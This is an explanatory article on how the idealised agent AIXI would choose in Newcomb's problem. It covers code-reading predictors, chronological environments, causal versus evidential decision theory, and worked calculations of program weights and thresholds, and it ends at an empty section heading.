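# AIXI in Newcomb's problem, and whether it can treat its own source code as an output

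## AIXI, Newcomb's problem and predictors that read code

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003) proposed it as a definition of the problem of artificial intelligence, which he thought nobody had yet stated precisely. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build one, but theorists still use it as a reference point. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, for example, Kim and Lee (2026) start from AIXI's definition to construct an agent that learns without a model of its environment.

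Newcomb's problem is a puzzle from decision theory in which someone must choose between two options after a reliable predictor has forecast the choice and set the payoffs based on that forecast. Problems in which the payoff depends on a prediction of the choice as well as the choice itself are called Newcomb-style problems. When the chooser is a computer program, the predictor can read its code, which is an unusually good source of information about what it will choose. AIXI's definition does not allow for this, because the agent and the world exchange only actions and percepts. How much that omission matters depends on the details of the definition.

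### The cycle of action and percept

Hutter divides time into cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent sends an action $a_k$ to its environment, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The agent's task is to maximize the sum of rewards up to some final cycle $m$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history.

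The agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards, not just the next one. In Hutter's chess example, each cycle is one move and the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it wins a game, so an agent that looked only one cycle ahead would play very badly.

Hutter also models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine does its calculations on a separate work tape that the other cannot access. The environment therefore receives the agent's actions but cannot read the calculations that produced them.

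### From programs to a formula

Suppose first that the agent knows its environment, meaning it knows the probability of every percept after every history and action. It can then find the best action by working backwards from the last cycle. For that cycle, it calculates each available action's average reward over the possible percepts and keeps the action with the highest average. It then moves one cycle earlier, adds the value it just found to that cycle's rewards, and repeats the procedure until it reaches the present.

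AIXI follows the same procedure without knowing its environment. It replaces the true environment with a mixture of all the environments that a computer program could generate. Each candidate is a program $q$ that runs on a fixed universal machine $U$, takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts as output. The weight of a program is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and shorter programs count for more. This is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the observations. Hutter took the weighting from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which assigns to a string the probability that a universal machine would print it if coin flips determined each bit of the program.

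Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the complete rule as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum covers one complete sequence of past and future actions and percepts, and adds up the weights of the programs that would return those percepts in response to those actions. The past is fixed, so programs that would have returned different past percepts are excluded, which is how AIXI learns. The square brackets contain the reward still to come in that sequence. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from cycle $m$, averaging over percepts and choosing the best action each time. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action rather than its value. The weights do not add up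 to one, but dividing them all by the same number would not change which action is best.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. An agent has two actions, Left and Right, lives for one cycle and receives only a reward of 0 or 1. Let there be just three programs:

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Reward after Left | Reward after Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4/16 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2/16 | 0 | 1 |
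| C | 4 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 |

With a single cycle, the formula reduces to one maximum and one sum. Going Left earns a reward under programs A and C, which have a combined weight of 5/16. Going Right earns one under B and C, which have a combined weight of 3/16, so the agent goes Left.

Now suppose the agent acts for two cycles and each program follows the same rule in both. If Left gives a reward of 0, only program B fits the observation, and the agent should switch to Right. If Left gives a reward of 1, programs A and C fit, and the agent should stay with Left. Starting with Left and adapting has a value of 12/16, while the best fixed pair of actions, Left twice, has a value of 10/16. Adapting does better because the second maximum is inside the first sum, so the agent picks its second action after it receives the first percept.

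The real mixture contains every program, so AIXI's hypothesis class (the set of environments with non-zero weight) is large. Hutter shows that the mixture's predictions converge on those of the true environment as the history grows, provided that environment is computable, but he notes that good predictions alone do not guarantee good behaviour. Leike (2016) shows in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an unlucky or adversarial choice of weights can cause AIXI to misbehave drastically. AIXI has also been claimed to be optimal in the sense that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. AIXI is ideal relative to its weights, so an appeal to its optimality cannot settle what a rational agent ought to do in Newcomb's problem.

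Hutter gives a second version of the rule, in which the agent searches over policies instead of single actions, evaluates each policy against every program consistent with the history, and performs the next action of the best one. He states that the two versions always produce the same actions. That result assumes that the environment's percepts depend only on the agent's actions. If a predictor responds to the policy itself, the two versions may choose different actions.

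### What the chronological condition forbids

All the environments in the class must be chronological. The percept of cycle $k$ may depend on the action of cycle $k$ and on anything earlier, but never on a later action. In the mechanical picture, the environment has to print each percept before it reads the next action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, state the condition for an environment $\nu$ as an inequality:

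$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;\ge\;\sum_{e_{t+1}}\nu(e_{1:t+1}\,\|\,a_{1:t+1})$$

The left side is the probability of the first $t$ percepts given the first $t$ actions. The right side adds up the probabilities of those percepts followed by each possible next percept, given one more action. Whatever that action is, the sum cannot exceed the left side. It may be smaller, because a program may stop without returning another percept. Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure, to distinguish it from an ordinary probability distribution, and AIXI's environments are chronological semimeasures.

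The condition rules out an environment that shows a full box in cycle 1 if and only if the agent takes one box in cycle 2, because that percept would depend on an action the environment has not yet received.

An environment that satisfies the condition can still fix a hidden fact at the start and reveal it later. It can compute a forecast from the agent's past behaviour and act on it. Its percepts can also be independent of the current action, which is how Hutter represents games with simultaneous moves. Since a percept may depend on the action just before it, whether a predictor scenario satisfies the condition can depend on the order in which the agent acts and observes.

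### An agent without source code

No program can compute AIXI's actions. The last sum in the formula runs over infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually print the required percepts. Hutter held that some algorithm could produce a series of guesses that settles on the right action, though nobody could be sure when it had settled. Leike proved that no algorithm can do this for AIXI, although it is possible for agents that come within any chosen margin of the best achievable value.

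The short formula above defines AIXI, but it is not source code. To provide an agent that has source code, Hutter constructed AIXItl, a computable agent limited to programs of length at most $l$ and running time at most $t$ per cycle. AIXItl compares policies, each of which is a program that must output an action and an estimate of its future reward in every cycle.

AIXItl uses only programs for which it has a proof that their estimate never exceeds their true expected reward under AIXI's mixture. Before its first cycle, it checks every string up to a set proof length, keeps the programs whose proofs are valid, and discards any program longer than $l$. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program on the history, stops any that exceeds $t$ steps and sets its estimate to zero, and performs the action of the program with the highest estimate.

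Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by these provable estimates, as any single program within the same limits. Each cycle takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps, and the search for proofs takes time exponential in the proof length. But the program itself is small, because its size grows only with the logarithm of $l$, $t$ and the proof length.

A predictor could therefore "read AIXI's source code" in two senses. It might reason about AIXI's definition, as one can for Left and Right above, with no guarantee of reaching an answer in harder cases. Or it might read the code of an approximation such as AIXItl and, given enough time, run it on the same history to get the same action. Having source code does not change how AIXItl rates its options, because the estimates in its contest refer to the same mixture of chronological environments that AIXI uses, in which percepts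 depend on the agent only through its actions.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had devised it. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box that holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds the million if the forecast was one-boxing and is empty if it was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

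| Payoff in dollars | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Two reasonable principles give opposite advice. Taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more whatever the forecast was, which favors two-boxing. But agents who one-box almost always find the million, and agents who two-box almost never do, which favors one-boxing.

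Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) turn these two lines of thought into rules. CDT rates an action by what it would cause, EDT by what one should expect on learning that the agent took it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write both with a hidden state $s$, here the content of the opaque box, an action $a$, a percept $e$ and a utility $u(e)$. Each rule picks the action with the highest expected utility:

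$$\text{EDT:}\quad \arg\max_a \sum_e u(e)\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

$$\text{CDT:}\quad \arg\max_a \sum_e u(e)\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

EDT and CDT differ only in the last factor. EDT uses the probability of the hidden state given the action, so it treats the action as evidence about what is in the box. CDT uses the probability of the hidden state without conditioning on the action, because the action cannot change what is already in the box.

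Everitt and colleagues assign equal prior probability to the opaque box being full or empty. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected payoff under EDT is 990,000 dollars for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. Under CDT, the figures are 500,000 and 501,000, and two-boxing stays 1,000 dollars ahead whatever probability the agent assigns to a full box. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff under EDT whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

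Philosophers have not settled the dispute. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 per cent of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3 per cent one-boxing. The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Defenders of CDT reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the problem is odd and rewards irrational choices, and that even a one-boxer facing an infallible predictor would have had 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes. Some of them grant that a rational person would prepare for the problem by becoming disposed to one-box, but still hold that one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are in place. This concession separates the merit of an act from the merit of being the kind of agent that performs it, which for a program depends on what its code does.

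Everitt and colleagues also describe a case that counts against EDT, in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and causes them discomfort. An agent who enjoys petting kittens is handed one. Petting it is evidence of infection, so EDT advises against it, even though petting has no effect on whether the agent is infected. CDT recommends petting the kitten, and Everitt and colleagues agree. In Newcomb's problem they side with EDT, because they think what matters is ending up with the most utility. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

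### Predictors with the program in hand

A predictor of human choices has to rely on character and past conduct. Everitt and colleagues note that a predictor of an artificial agent may have the agent's source code. The predictor reads the code, works out what the program will return when it faces the two boxes, and fills the opaque box accordingly before the program runs. It may do this by running a copy of the program on the same input or by proving what the code will return. If the program always halts and uses no randomness, a predictor with enough computing time can always predict correctly.

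The forecast and the choice are correlated because both follow from the same source code, just as two calculators show the same result for the same sum without either causing the other's answer. Everitt and colleagues give the related example of a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with the same source code as the agent, who defects if and only if the agent defects. In this game, each player gains by defecting (betraying the other), but both do better if neither defects than if both do. They call the connection logical and concede that the causal graphs behind their own formulas leave it out.

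Exact prediction also creates a problem for EDT, which can condition on an action only if that action has positive probability. Everitt and colleagues therefore give their predictor a small chance of error and their agent some uncertainty about its own behaviour. This avoids a failure that Demski and Garrabrant describe, in which an agent that can deduce from its own code that it will not perform some action gives that action probability zero, and the expected utility of performing it becomes zero divided by zero.

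### Agents outside and inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what is missing from AIXI. Alexei plays a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. His brain is not part of the game. He is a dualistic agent, meaning that he is separate from his environment and connected to it only by actions and percepts. Emmy is an embedded agent. She lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and may share it with other copies of herself. For a computer program, being embedded means that the environment stores and runs it.

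AIXI, like Alexei, is separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter call it a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind from matter, because nothing that happens in its environment can overwrite its policy. Hutter's 2003 text describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but in the weaker sense that the two interact. A predictor that reads code belongs in Emmy's world, where an agent's program is an object that others can inspect, copy or alter.

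A decision problem for a dualistic agent must specify the probability of each percept after each action. Everitt and colleagues argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't, because it doesn't specify whether the probability of finding the million changes with the action, as in EDT, or stays fixed, as in CDT. Either one-boxing or two-boxing can be the right answer, depending on which probabilities are supplied. AIXI takes these probabilities from the mixture, so its choice depends on which programs fit the history and how much weight they have.

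Two questions need separate answers. The first is what AIXI chooses in a Newcomb-style problem. Calculating this requires first specifying the actions and percepts, their order, and what the agent has already experienced.

The other question is whether AIXI can choose its own program. Its formula selects from a fixed set of actions, which does not include the selection rule itself. The set can be very large, though. Hutter suggests using strings of 2<sup>16</sup> bits as actions, and a string that long can encode a program. AIXItl's own code might well fit in one, but AIXI has no code to write down. A program written to the output tape is still only an action, and it becomes the agent's program only if something in the environment then runs it in the agent's place.

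## How AIXI evaluates a single Newcomb choice

AIXI's choice depends on the order of events, so suppose they happen as follows. AIXI has lived for many cycles and learned much about its environment. The predictor makes its forecast, either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and closes it. AIXI observes the closed boxes and then outputs one of two actions, "one box" or "both boxes". The percept it then receives shows what the opaque box held, and its reward is the number of dollars it collects. This is AIXI's last cycle, so it has no later rewards to consider.

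AIXI learns what is in the opaque box only after it has acted, so the chronological condition allows a program in the mixture to read the action before computing the box's contents. The weight of such programs determines whether AIXI takes one box or two.

### Three kinds of program

The programs that fit everything AIXI has observed up to the choice differ in what they return next. "Full-box" programs put the million in the opaque box whatever AIXI does, and "empty-box" programs leave the box empty whatever AIXI does. "Linked" programs read AIXI's action and put the million in the opaque box if and only if AIXI takes one box.

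| Kind of program | Total weight | Reward for one box | Reward for both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-box | $w_1$ | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Empty-box | $w_2$ | 0 | 1,000 |
| Linked | $w_3$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The calculation below is an illustration that uses these three simplified kinds of program, not a published result. Scale the weights so that they add up to one, which does not affect the choice. The expected rewards are then:

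$$V(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,(w_1+w_3)$$

$$V(\text{both boxes}) = 1{,}001{,}000\,w_1+1{,}000\,(w_2+w_3) = 1{,}000{,}000\,w_1+1{,}000$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $1{,}000{,}000\,w_3-1{,}000$. AIXI therefore takes one box exactly when $w_3$ is greater than 0.001.

AIXI's confidence that the box is full doesn't affect its choice, because the weight of the full-box programs cancels out. AIXI can also prefer one box while thinking that a link between its action and the contents is unlikely. If it gives 99.8 per cent of the weight to programs that fix the contents in advance and 0.2 per cent to linked programs, it expects taking one box to gain it 2,000 dollars from the possible link and lose it 1,000 dollars.

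The threshold is the transparent box's prize divided by the opaque box's prize. If the transparent box held 500,000 dollars instead of 1,000, linked programs would need more than half the weight for AIXI to take only the opaque box.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the threshold also corresponds to a difference in program length. If the mixture contained just one empty-box program and one linked program that was $k$ bits longer, the linked program's share of the weight would be $1/(2^k+1)$. At nine bits the share is 1/513, or about 0.00195, and AIXI takes one box. At ten bits it is 1/1,025, or about 0.00098, and AIXI takes both. Ten bits is little more than one character of ordinary text, and switching to a different universal machine $U$ can easily change program lengths by more than that. Two versions of AIXI with the same history but different universal machines could therefore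 make different choices.

A linked program can allow for a predictor that makes mistakes. If the program makes the forecast match the action with probability $p$, the threshold rises to $0.001/(2p-1)$. For a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 0.00102. It reaches one at 50.05 per cent accuracy, where evidential decision theory (EDT) is indifferent between the two choices.

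Contrarian programs in the mixture are a more serious complication. They fill the box if and only if AIXI takes *both* boxes. If they have weight $w_4$, AIXI takes one box only when $w_3-w_4$ is greater than 0.001. A contrarian program is a linked program with one condition reversed, so the two should have similar lengths. An AIXI that knew nothing about predictors might give them nearly equal weight, in which case they would roughly cancel and it would take both boxes. For AIXI to take one box, something in its history has to make the linked programs simpler overall than the contrarian ones.

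### The case for a small weight on linked programs

People who have studied the definition disagree about how much weight linked programs would have. Those who expect AIXI to take both boxes argue that by the time it meets the predictor, it will have observed that the world follows regular physical laws, so most of the weight should be on programs that resemble physics and simulate the world forward in time.

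AIXI's action has to enter such a simulation somewhere. A natural place is the wire that controls the agent's body, at the moment the agent acts. By then, the simulated predictor has already reasoned about AIXI and either filled the box or left it empty, so the signal on the wire doesn't affect the contents. To make the contents depend on the action, the program would need an extra rule that gives the predictor the value of the signal, which would make the program longer.

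On this view, AIXI can also work out which forecast the predictor made. Taking both boxes yields more under both full-box and empty-box programs. A predictor can follow this argument without calculating AIXI's formula, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. AIXI can follow the predictor's reasoning in turn, so it shifts weight from full-box programs to empty-box ones. It then expects nothing from the opaque box alone and 1,000 dollars from both boxes, so it takes both and finds the opaque box empty, as expected.

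Critics of AIXI who accept this argument blame the hypothesis class. The predictor succeeds because AIXI's own definition is a common cause of the forecast and AIXI's action. None of the programs in the mixture can represent this, because none of them produces AIXI's action. AIXI's formula feeds "one box" and "both boxes" into the same program and compares the results. AIXI can therefore believe that the predictor has correctly forecast two-boxing, but it can't represent that the forecast would have been different if its definition led to a different choice. Further learning can't correct this, because no program in the hypothesis class contains the explanation.

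### Contents that the program works out late

Those who expect AIXI to take one box reply that a linked program doesn't need time travel. It can use lazy evaluation, which means putting off a calculation until something needs the result. A program in AIXI's mixture could simulate everything AIXI sees the predictor do while leaving the forecast blank. After reading AIXI's action, the program would fill in the forecast and the box's contents, then return the percept. In the simulated history, the predictor put the money in the box yesterday, even though the program only calculated this today. AIXI's formula uses only the percepts that the program returns, so the order of the program's internal calculations doesn't affect it.

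A related argument assumes that the world is deterministic, so its starting state settles both what AIXI will do and what the predictor will forecast. A world where AIXI takes one box must therefore have started in a different state from a world where it takes both. A linked program can treat AIXI's action as information about the starting state, which the predictor has also examined. The program already has to read the action to move the agent's body, so using it again might add only a few bits.

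The chronological condition limits this argument. A fact about the starting state of the world would normally affect many things AIXI sees before it chooses, such as the predictor's expression. But a program must print those percepts before it reads the action, so they can't depend on the action. A linked program must therefore describe a world in which the predictor knows something about AIXI's future action, but AIXI sees no trace of that knowledge until it has chosen.

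Supporters of linked programs say that the opaque box is meant to hide exactly this information. That is a fair reply about the box, but AIXI may have other clues to the forecast. If the predictor fills the box in another room and never meets AIXI, a linked program only has to leave one number blank. If the predictor talks to AIXI after making the forecast, the program has to produce a whole conversation without revealing the forecast, and would probably be longer.

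### What counts as evidence for the setup

A second argument for one-boxing starts from the stipulation that the agent in Newcomb's problem knows the predictor is reliable. AIXI's beliefs are the weights on its programs. If nearly all the weight is on full-box and empty-box programs, then for at least one of the two actions, AIXI expects that taking it would probably prove the forecast wrong. Supporters of one-boxing conclude that such an AIXI doesn't yet believe it faces a reliable predictor. They hold that having enough evidence for the setup means having enough weight on linked programs, so an AIXI that understands its situation takes one box.

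The other side replies that a reliable predictor only has to be right about the choice the agent actually makes. An AIXI that is sure the box is empty and takes both boxes is consistent with that condition. It also believes that taking one box would have proved the predictor wrong, but it doesn't take one box. The two sides therefore disagree about whether "reliable" covers only the actual choice or every choice the agent might have made. Statements of Newcomb's problem usually don't specify which.

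Suppose AIXI watches the predictor play 1,000 games against other agents. About half of them take one box and half take both, in no obvious pattern, and the predictor is right every time. A program that stores the choices and forecasts separately needs about 2,000 bits, while one that stores the choices and derives the forecasts from them needs about 1,000, so AIXI gives the shorter program about $2^{1000}$ times as much prior weight. Both sides agree that AIXI would find the connection between choices and forecasts.

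They differ on what happens when AIXI's own turn comes. The other agents' choices were part of AIXI's percepts, so a program had to produce them and could derive the forecasts from the same source. But a program receives AIXI's own choice as an input rather than producing it. A linked program extends the pattern by making the forecast equal to whatever the player does. In a full-box or empty-box program, the predictor reaches a forecast from information available in advance.

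The 1,000 games do not directly distinguish between these extensions, because the extensions all predict the same percepts up to the moment of choice. Evidence changes the relative weight of two programs only when they predict it differently. This is also a problem for another argument for one-boxing, that although a linked program might need up to a hundred extra bits, a camera delivers hundreds of bits in a fraction of a second. If a linked program is a hundred bits longer than an empty-box program and both account for every bit of the video, the linked program still has $2^{-100}$ of the other's weight.

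AIXI's history can still matter indirectly, by affecting which complete program is shortest. If the shortest account of the 1,000 games is a general rule that forecasts match actions, applying that rule to AIXI's own game adds no bits, but making an exception would. If the shortest account is a detailed simulation of a predictor studying each player, the program that links the forecast to AIXI's action needs the exception. Similarly, if AIXI has learned a language and found a speaker truthful, it may have a short program in which whatever the speaker announces comes true, including an announcement about the boxes. Results from AIXI's own earlier rounds would be more direct evidence, because the programs make different predictions about them, but a single choice provides no such results.

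The predictor can be right in either case. If it calculates that $w_3$ is above the threshold, it predicts one-boxing and fills the box, and AIXI collects the million. A full-box program describes this game correctly, because the box was full before AIXI acted, but AIXI does well because it gave more than 0.1% of its weight to a different description. If $w_3$ is below the threshold, the predictor leaves the box empty and AIXI collects 1,000 dollars. The predictor only needs to know which side of the threshold $w_3$ is on, but no general method can calculate the weights exactly. When $w_3$ is close to 0.001, even a very capable predictor might not be able to tell which side it is on.

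### Do the programs take actions as inputs?

One version of the argument for one-boxing assumes that the programs in AIXI's mixture take no input and print complete histories, including AIXI's own actions. AIXI would discard the programs whose output doesn't match its history so far and group the rest by the action they print next. It would evaluate one-boxing by averaging the rewards over the programs that print "one box", and two-boxing by averaging over those that print "both boxes".

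On this account, AIXI one-boxes if the predictor is reliable. If 99 per cent of the weight on one-boxing histories is on those with a full box, and 99 per cent of the weight on two-boxing histories is on those with an empty one, the expected rewards are 990,000 dollars for one-boxing and 11,000 dollars for two-boxing. EDT gives the same figures, because averaging over the histories that contain an action is the same as conditioning on that action.

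AIXI's definition rules this reading out. Its formula adds up the weights of programs $q$ for which $U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$, so the actions are inputs and only the observations and rewards are outputs. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, likewise define an environment as taking a sequence of actions and returning probabilities for percepts. They add that an environment isn't a probability distribution over actions, although the usual notation makes it look like one by putting actions after the conditioning bar.

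The mistake is easy to make because Hutter took AIXI's weights from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which programs do print their strings without any input. An agent could instead use a joint distribution over its actions and percepts, but it would be a different agent from AIXI.

### Programs that stop when AIXI contradicts them

A program that takes actions as inputs can still imitate one that prints them. It assumes a forecast and waits for AIXI's action. If the action matches the forecast, the program returns the appropriate percept; otherwise it loops forever and returns nothing. A "full-or-stop" program assumes a forecast of one-boxing and a full box, while an "empty-or-stop" program assumes a forecast of two-boxing and an empty box. Neither program ever gives AIXI a percept that shows the predictor to be wrong.

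Evaluating these programs requires knowing how AIXI treats a percept that never arrives. Martin and colleagues consider environments whose probabilities add up to less than one, and interpret the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that any policy has the same value in such an environment as in one where the missing probability leads to a permanent "death state" in which every reward is 0. The values are equal because expected value is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities, and neither a missing percept nor a reward of 0 adds anything to that sum. AIXI therefore implicitly assigns death a value of 0.

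Let $h_1$ be the weight of the full-or-stop programs and $h_2$ the weight of the empty-or-stop programs. If there are no other programs, one-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,h_1$, because the empty-or-stop programs return nothing, and two-boxing is worth $1{,}000\,h_2$. With equal weights of 0.5, the values are 500,000 and 500, so AIXI takes one box. It takes both only if $h_2$ is more than 1,000 times $h_1$. These programs can therefore lead AIXI to one-box even though none of them uses AIXI's action to decide what is in the box.

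But this depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Subtracting the same amount from every reward makes a difference here because the value of a missing percept stays at 0. Normally it would make no difference, because it would lower the value of every option equally. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment and has at least one option with a non-zero value. They prove that it avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death if its rewards are never negative, and takes such an action, when one is available, if all its rewards are negative.

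In Newcomb's problem, each action leads to only some probability of a missing percept, so those two theorems don't apply directly, but the same arithmetic does. Suppose $h_1$ is 0.9 and $h_2$ is 0.1:

| Subtracted from every reward | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900,000 | 100 | One box |
| 1,001,000 | −900 | −100,000 | One box |
| 2,000,000 | −900,000 | −199,900 | Both boxes |

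In the second row, the highest possible reward is exactly 0 and all the others are negative. AIXI still takes one box there, and would take both only if $h_1$ were more than 1,000 times $h_2$. With the weights in the table, it switches to taking both once the subtracted amount passes 1,124,875. When all the rewards are far below zero, a missing percept is the best outcome, so AIXI prefers to take both boxes because doing so contradicts the full-or-stop programs, which have 90 per cent of the weight. If the two weights were equal, both actions would be equally likely to lead to a missing percept, and no shift in the rewards would change the choice.

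Later cycles have a similar effect. Suppose AIXI expects to collect another 1,000,000 dollars later if it survives the choice, and that $h_1$ is 0.1 and $h_2$ is 0.9. One-boxing is then worth 200,000 dollars and two-boxing 900,900, so AIXI takes both boxes even though no reward is negative. The expected later reward increases how much AIXI would lose by contradicting the programs that hold most of the weight.

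No evidence AIXI could receive would favour the instruction to loop forever when the forecast and the action differ. If AIXI's action matches the forecast, an otherwise identical program without the instruction predicts the same percept. If they differ, only the program without the instruction returns a percept, and receiving one refutes the program with it. Supporters of these programs argue that a limited amount of evidence should make up for the instruction's length, because it adds only a small, fixed number of bits, but even a small loss of weight can't be made up without evidence that favours the instruction.

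Martin and colleagues prove a related general result by comparing a risky environment with a safe version in which the probabilities add up to one. While the agent survives, its belief in the risky version never increases relative to its belief in the safe one. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky version, and the agent can't learn from that.

The extra instruction must therefore be very short. Suppose full-box and empty-box programs have equal weight, and each has a copy with a stopping instruction that adds $b$ bits. With the original dollar rewards and no later cycles, AIXI takes one box only if $2^{-b}$ is greater than about 0.002, so $b$ can be at most eight. If AIXI has become almost certain that the box is empty, even eight bits is too many, because the full-box program then has low weight and so does its full-or-stop copy.

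Some variants avoid missing percepts. A program could simulate both possible forecasts and discard the simulation that doesn't match AIXI's action, or it could search for a complete history in which the forecast and the action agree. Either program returns a percept for each action, so it is a linked program, and the position of zero no longer matters. Infra-Bayesianism, a newer approach to decisions under uncertainty, instead assigns a reward to the case in which the agent contradicts a prediction.

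### A rule that can be causal or evidential

These calculations leave open whether AIXI follows causal decision theory (CDT) or EDT. Everitt and colleagues show that the same question arises when someone applies a dualistic decision theory to an agent that is part of its environment. They start from the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, which chooses an action $a$ as follows:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_e P_a(e)\,u(e)$$

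Here $P_a(e)$ is the probability of percept $e$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $u(e)$ is the utility of that percept. Savage's theory takes these probabilities as given. It is usually clear what they should be for a dualistic agent, but not in Newcomb's problem, because the hidden state of the world (the contents of the box) is related to both the action and the percept.

Everitt and colleagues represent this with a causal graph in which the hidden state $s$ influences the action and the percept, so that $P(s,a,e)=P(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,P(e\mid s,a)$. Conditioning on the action gives EDT's $P_a$. Treating the action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, removes the factor $P(a\mid s)$ and gives CDT's $P_a$. Both fit Savage's formula, so the formula doesn't determine which one to use.

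AIXI's mixture provides $P_a$ through the weights of its programs. In the three-way calculation above, the probability of finding a full box is $w_1+w_3$ after one-boxing and $w_1$ after two-boxing. Different weights reproduce the figures for both theories:

| $w_1$ (full-box) | $w_2$ (empty-box) | $w_3$ (linked) | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Same figures as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
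| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 500,000 | 501,000 | CDT, with even odds of a full box |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 990,000 | 11,000 | EDT, with a 99 per cent accurate predictor |

Excluding every program that reads the action before settling the contents of the box might make AIXI follow CDT, but only if we specify which part of a program represents the box and which facts count as part of the hidden state. AIXI's definition specifies neither, because it refers only to actions and percepts. Everitt and colleagues show that the choice of hidden state matters for CDT. They rewrite an environment with several hidden states as one with a single hidden state, treating the remaining uncertainty as chance. The probabilities of actions and percepts stay the same, as does EDT's advice, but CDT's advice can change. They conclude that whoever models the problem has to decide what belongs in the hidden state, and that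 no general principle for doing so exists yet.

One-boxing would not show that AIXI reasons evidentially, either, because inside a linked program, changing the action changes what AIXI finds in the box. A CDT agent that assigned more than a 0.1 per cent chance to the world working this way would also take one box.

### Is taking both boxes a mistake?

Critics who say that AIXI fails Newcomb's problem usually assume that one-boxing is correct. Causal theorists deny that taking both boxes is a mistake, because the opaque box is already empty when AIXI acts, and taking both gets it 1,000 dollars instead of nothing.

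*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a theory that recommends one-boxing, describes several situations in which rational agents end up worse off than irrational ones. In one, the police arrest Twinky and her clone, each of whom cares only about her own sentence. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing shortens Twinky's sentence whatever her clone does, from one year to none or from ten years to five. Two rational clones therefore serve five years each, while two irrational clones who stay silent serve one year each. A causal theorist still considers confessing rational and concludes that being rational can leave people worse off.

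AIXI's formula can also handle the prisoner's dilemma if the agent's reward is minus the number of years it spends in prison. Let $w_1$ now be the weight of programs in which the other prisoner stays silent, $w_2$ the weight of those in which she confesses, and $w_3$ the weight of those in which she does whatever the agent does. The agent stays silent only if $4w_3$ is greater than $w_1+5w_2$. If it is sure that a prisoner who chooses independently would stay silent, $w_3$ has to be above 0.2. If it is sure that she would confess, $w_3$ has to be above about 0.56. Both thresholds are hundreds of times higher than in Newcomb's problem, where the million dollars makes it worth acting on even a slight chance that the agent's choice and the prediction are linked.

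Causal theorists and supporters of one-boxing can both accept AIXI's arithmetic. A causal theorist can say that an AIXI with no weight on linked programs understands the situation correctly, since its action can't change what is in the box. By the same standard, an AIXI that one-boxes because $w_3$ is 0.002 gives up 1,000 dollars due to a false hypothesis. A supporter of one-boxing would answer that the false hypothesis at least leads AIXI to the choice that wins the million. Both can agree that AIXI has no accurate explanation of why the predictor is right about it, because that explanation would have to include AIXI itself.

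## Repeated play, visible boxes and predictors outside the hypothesis class

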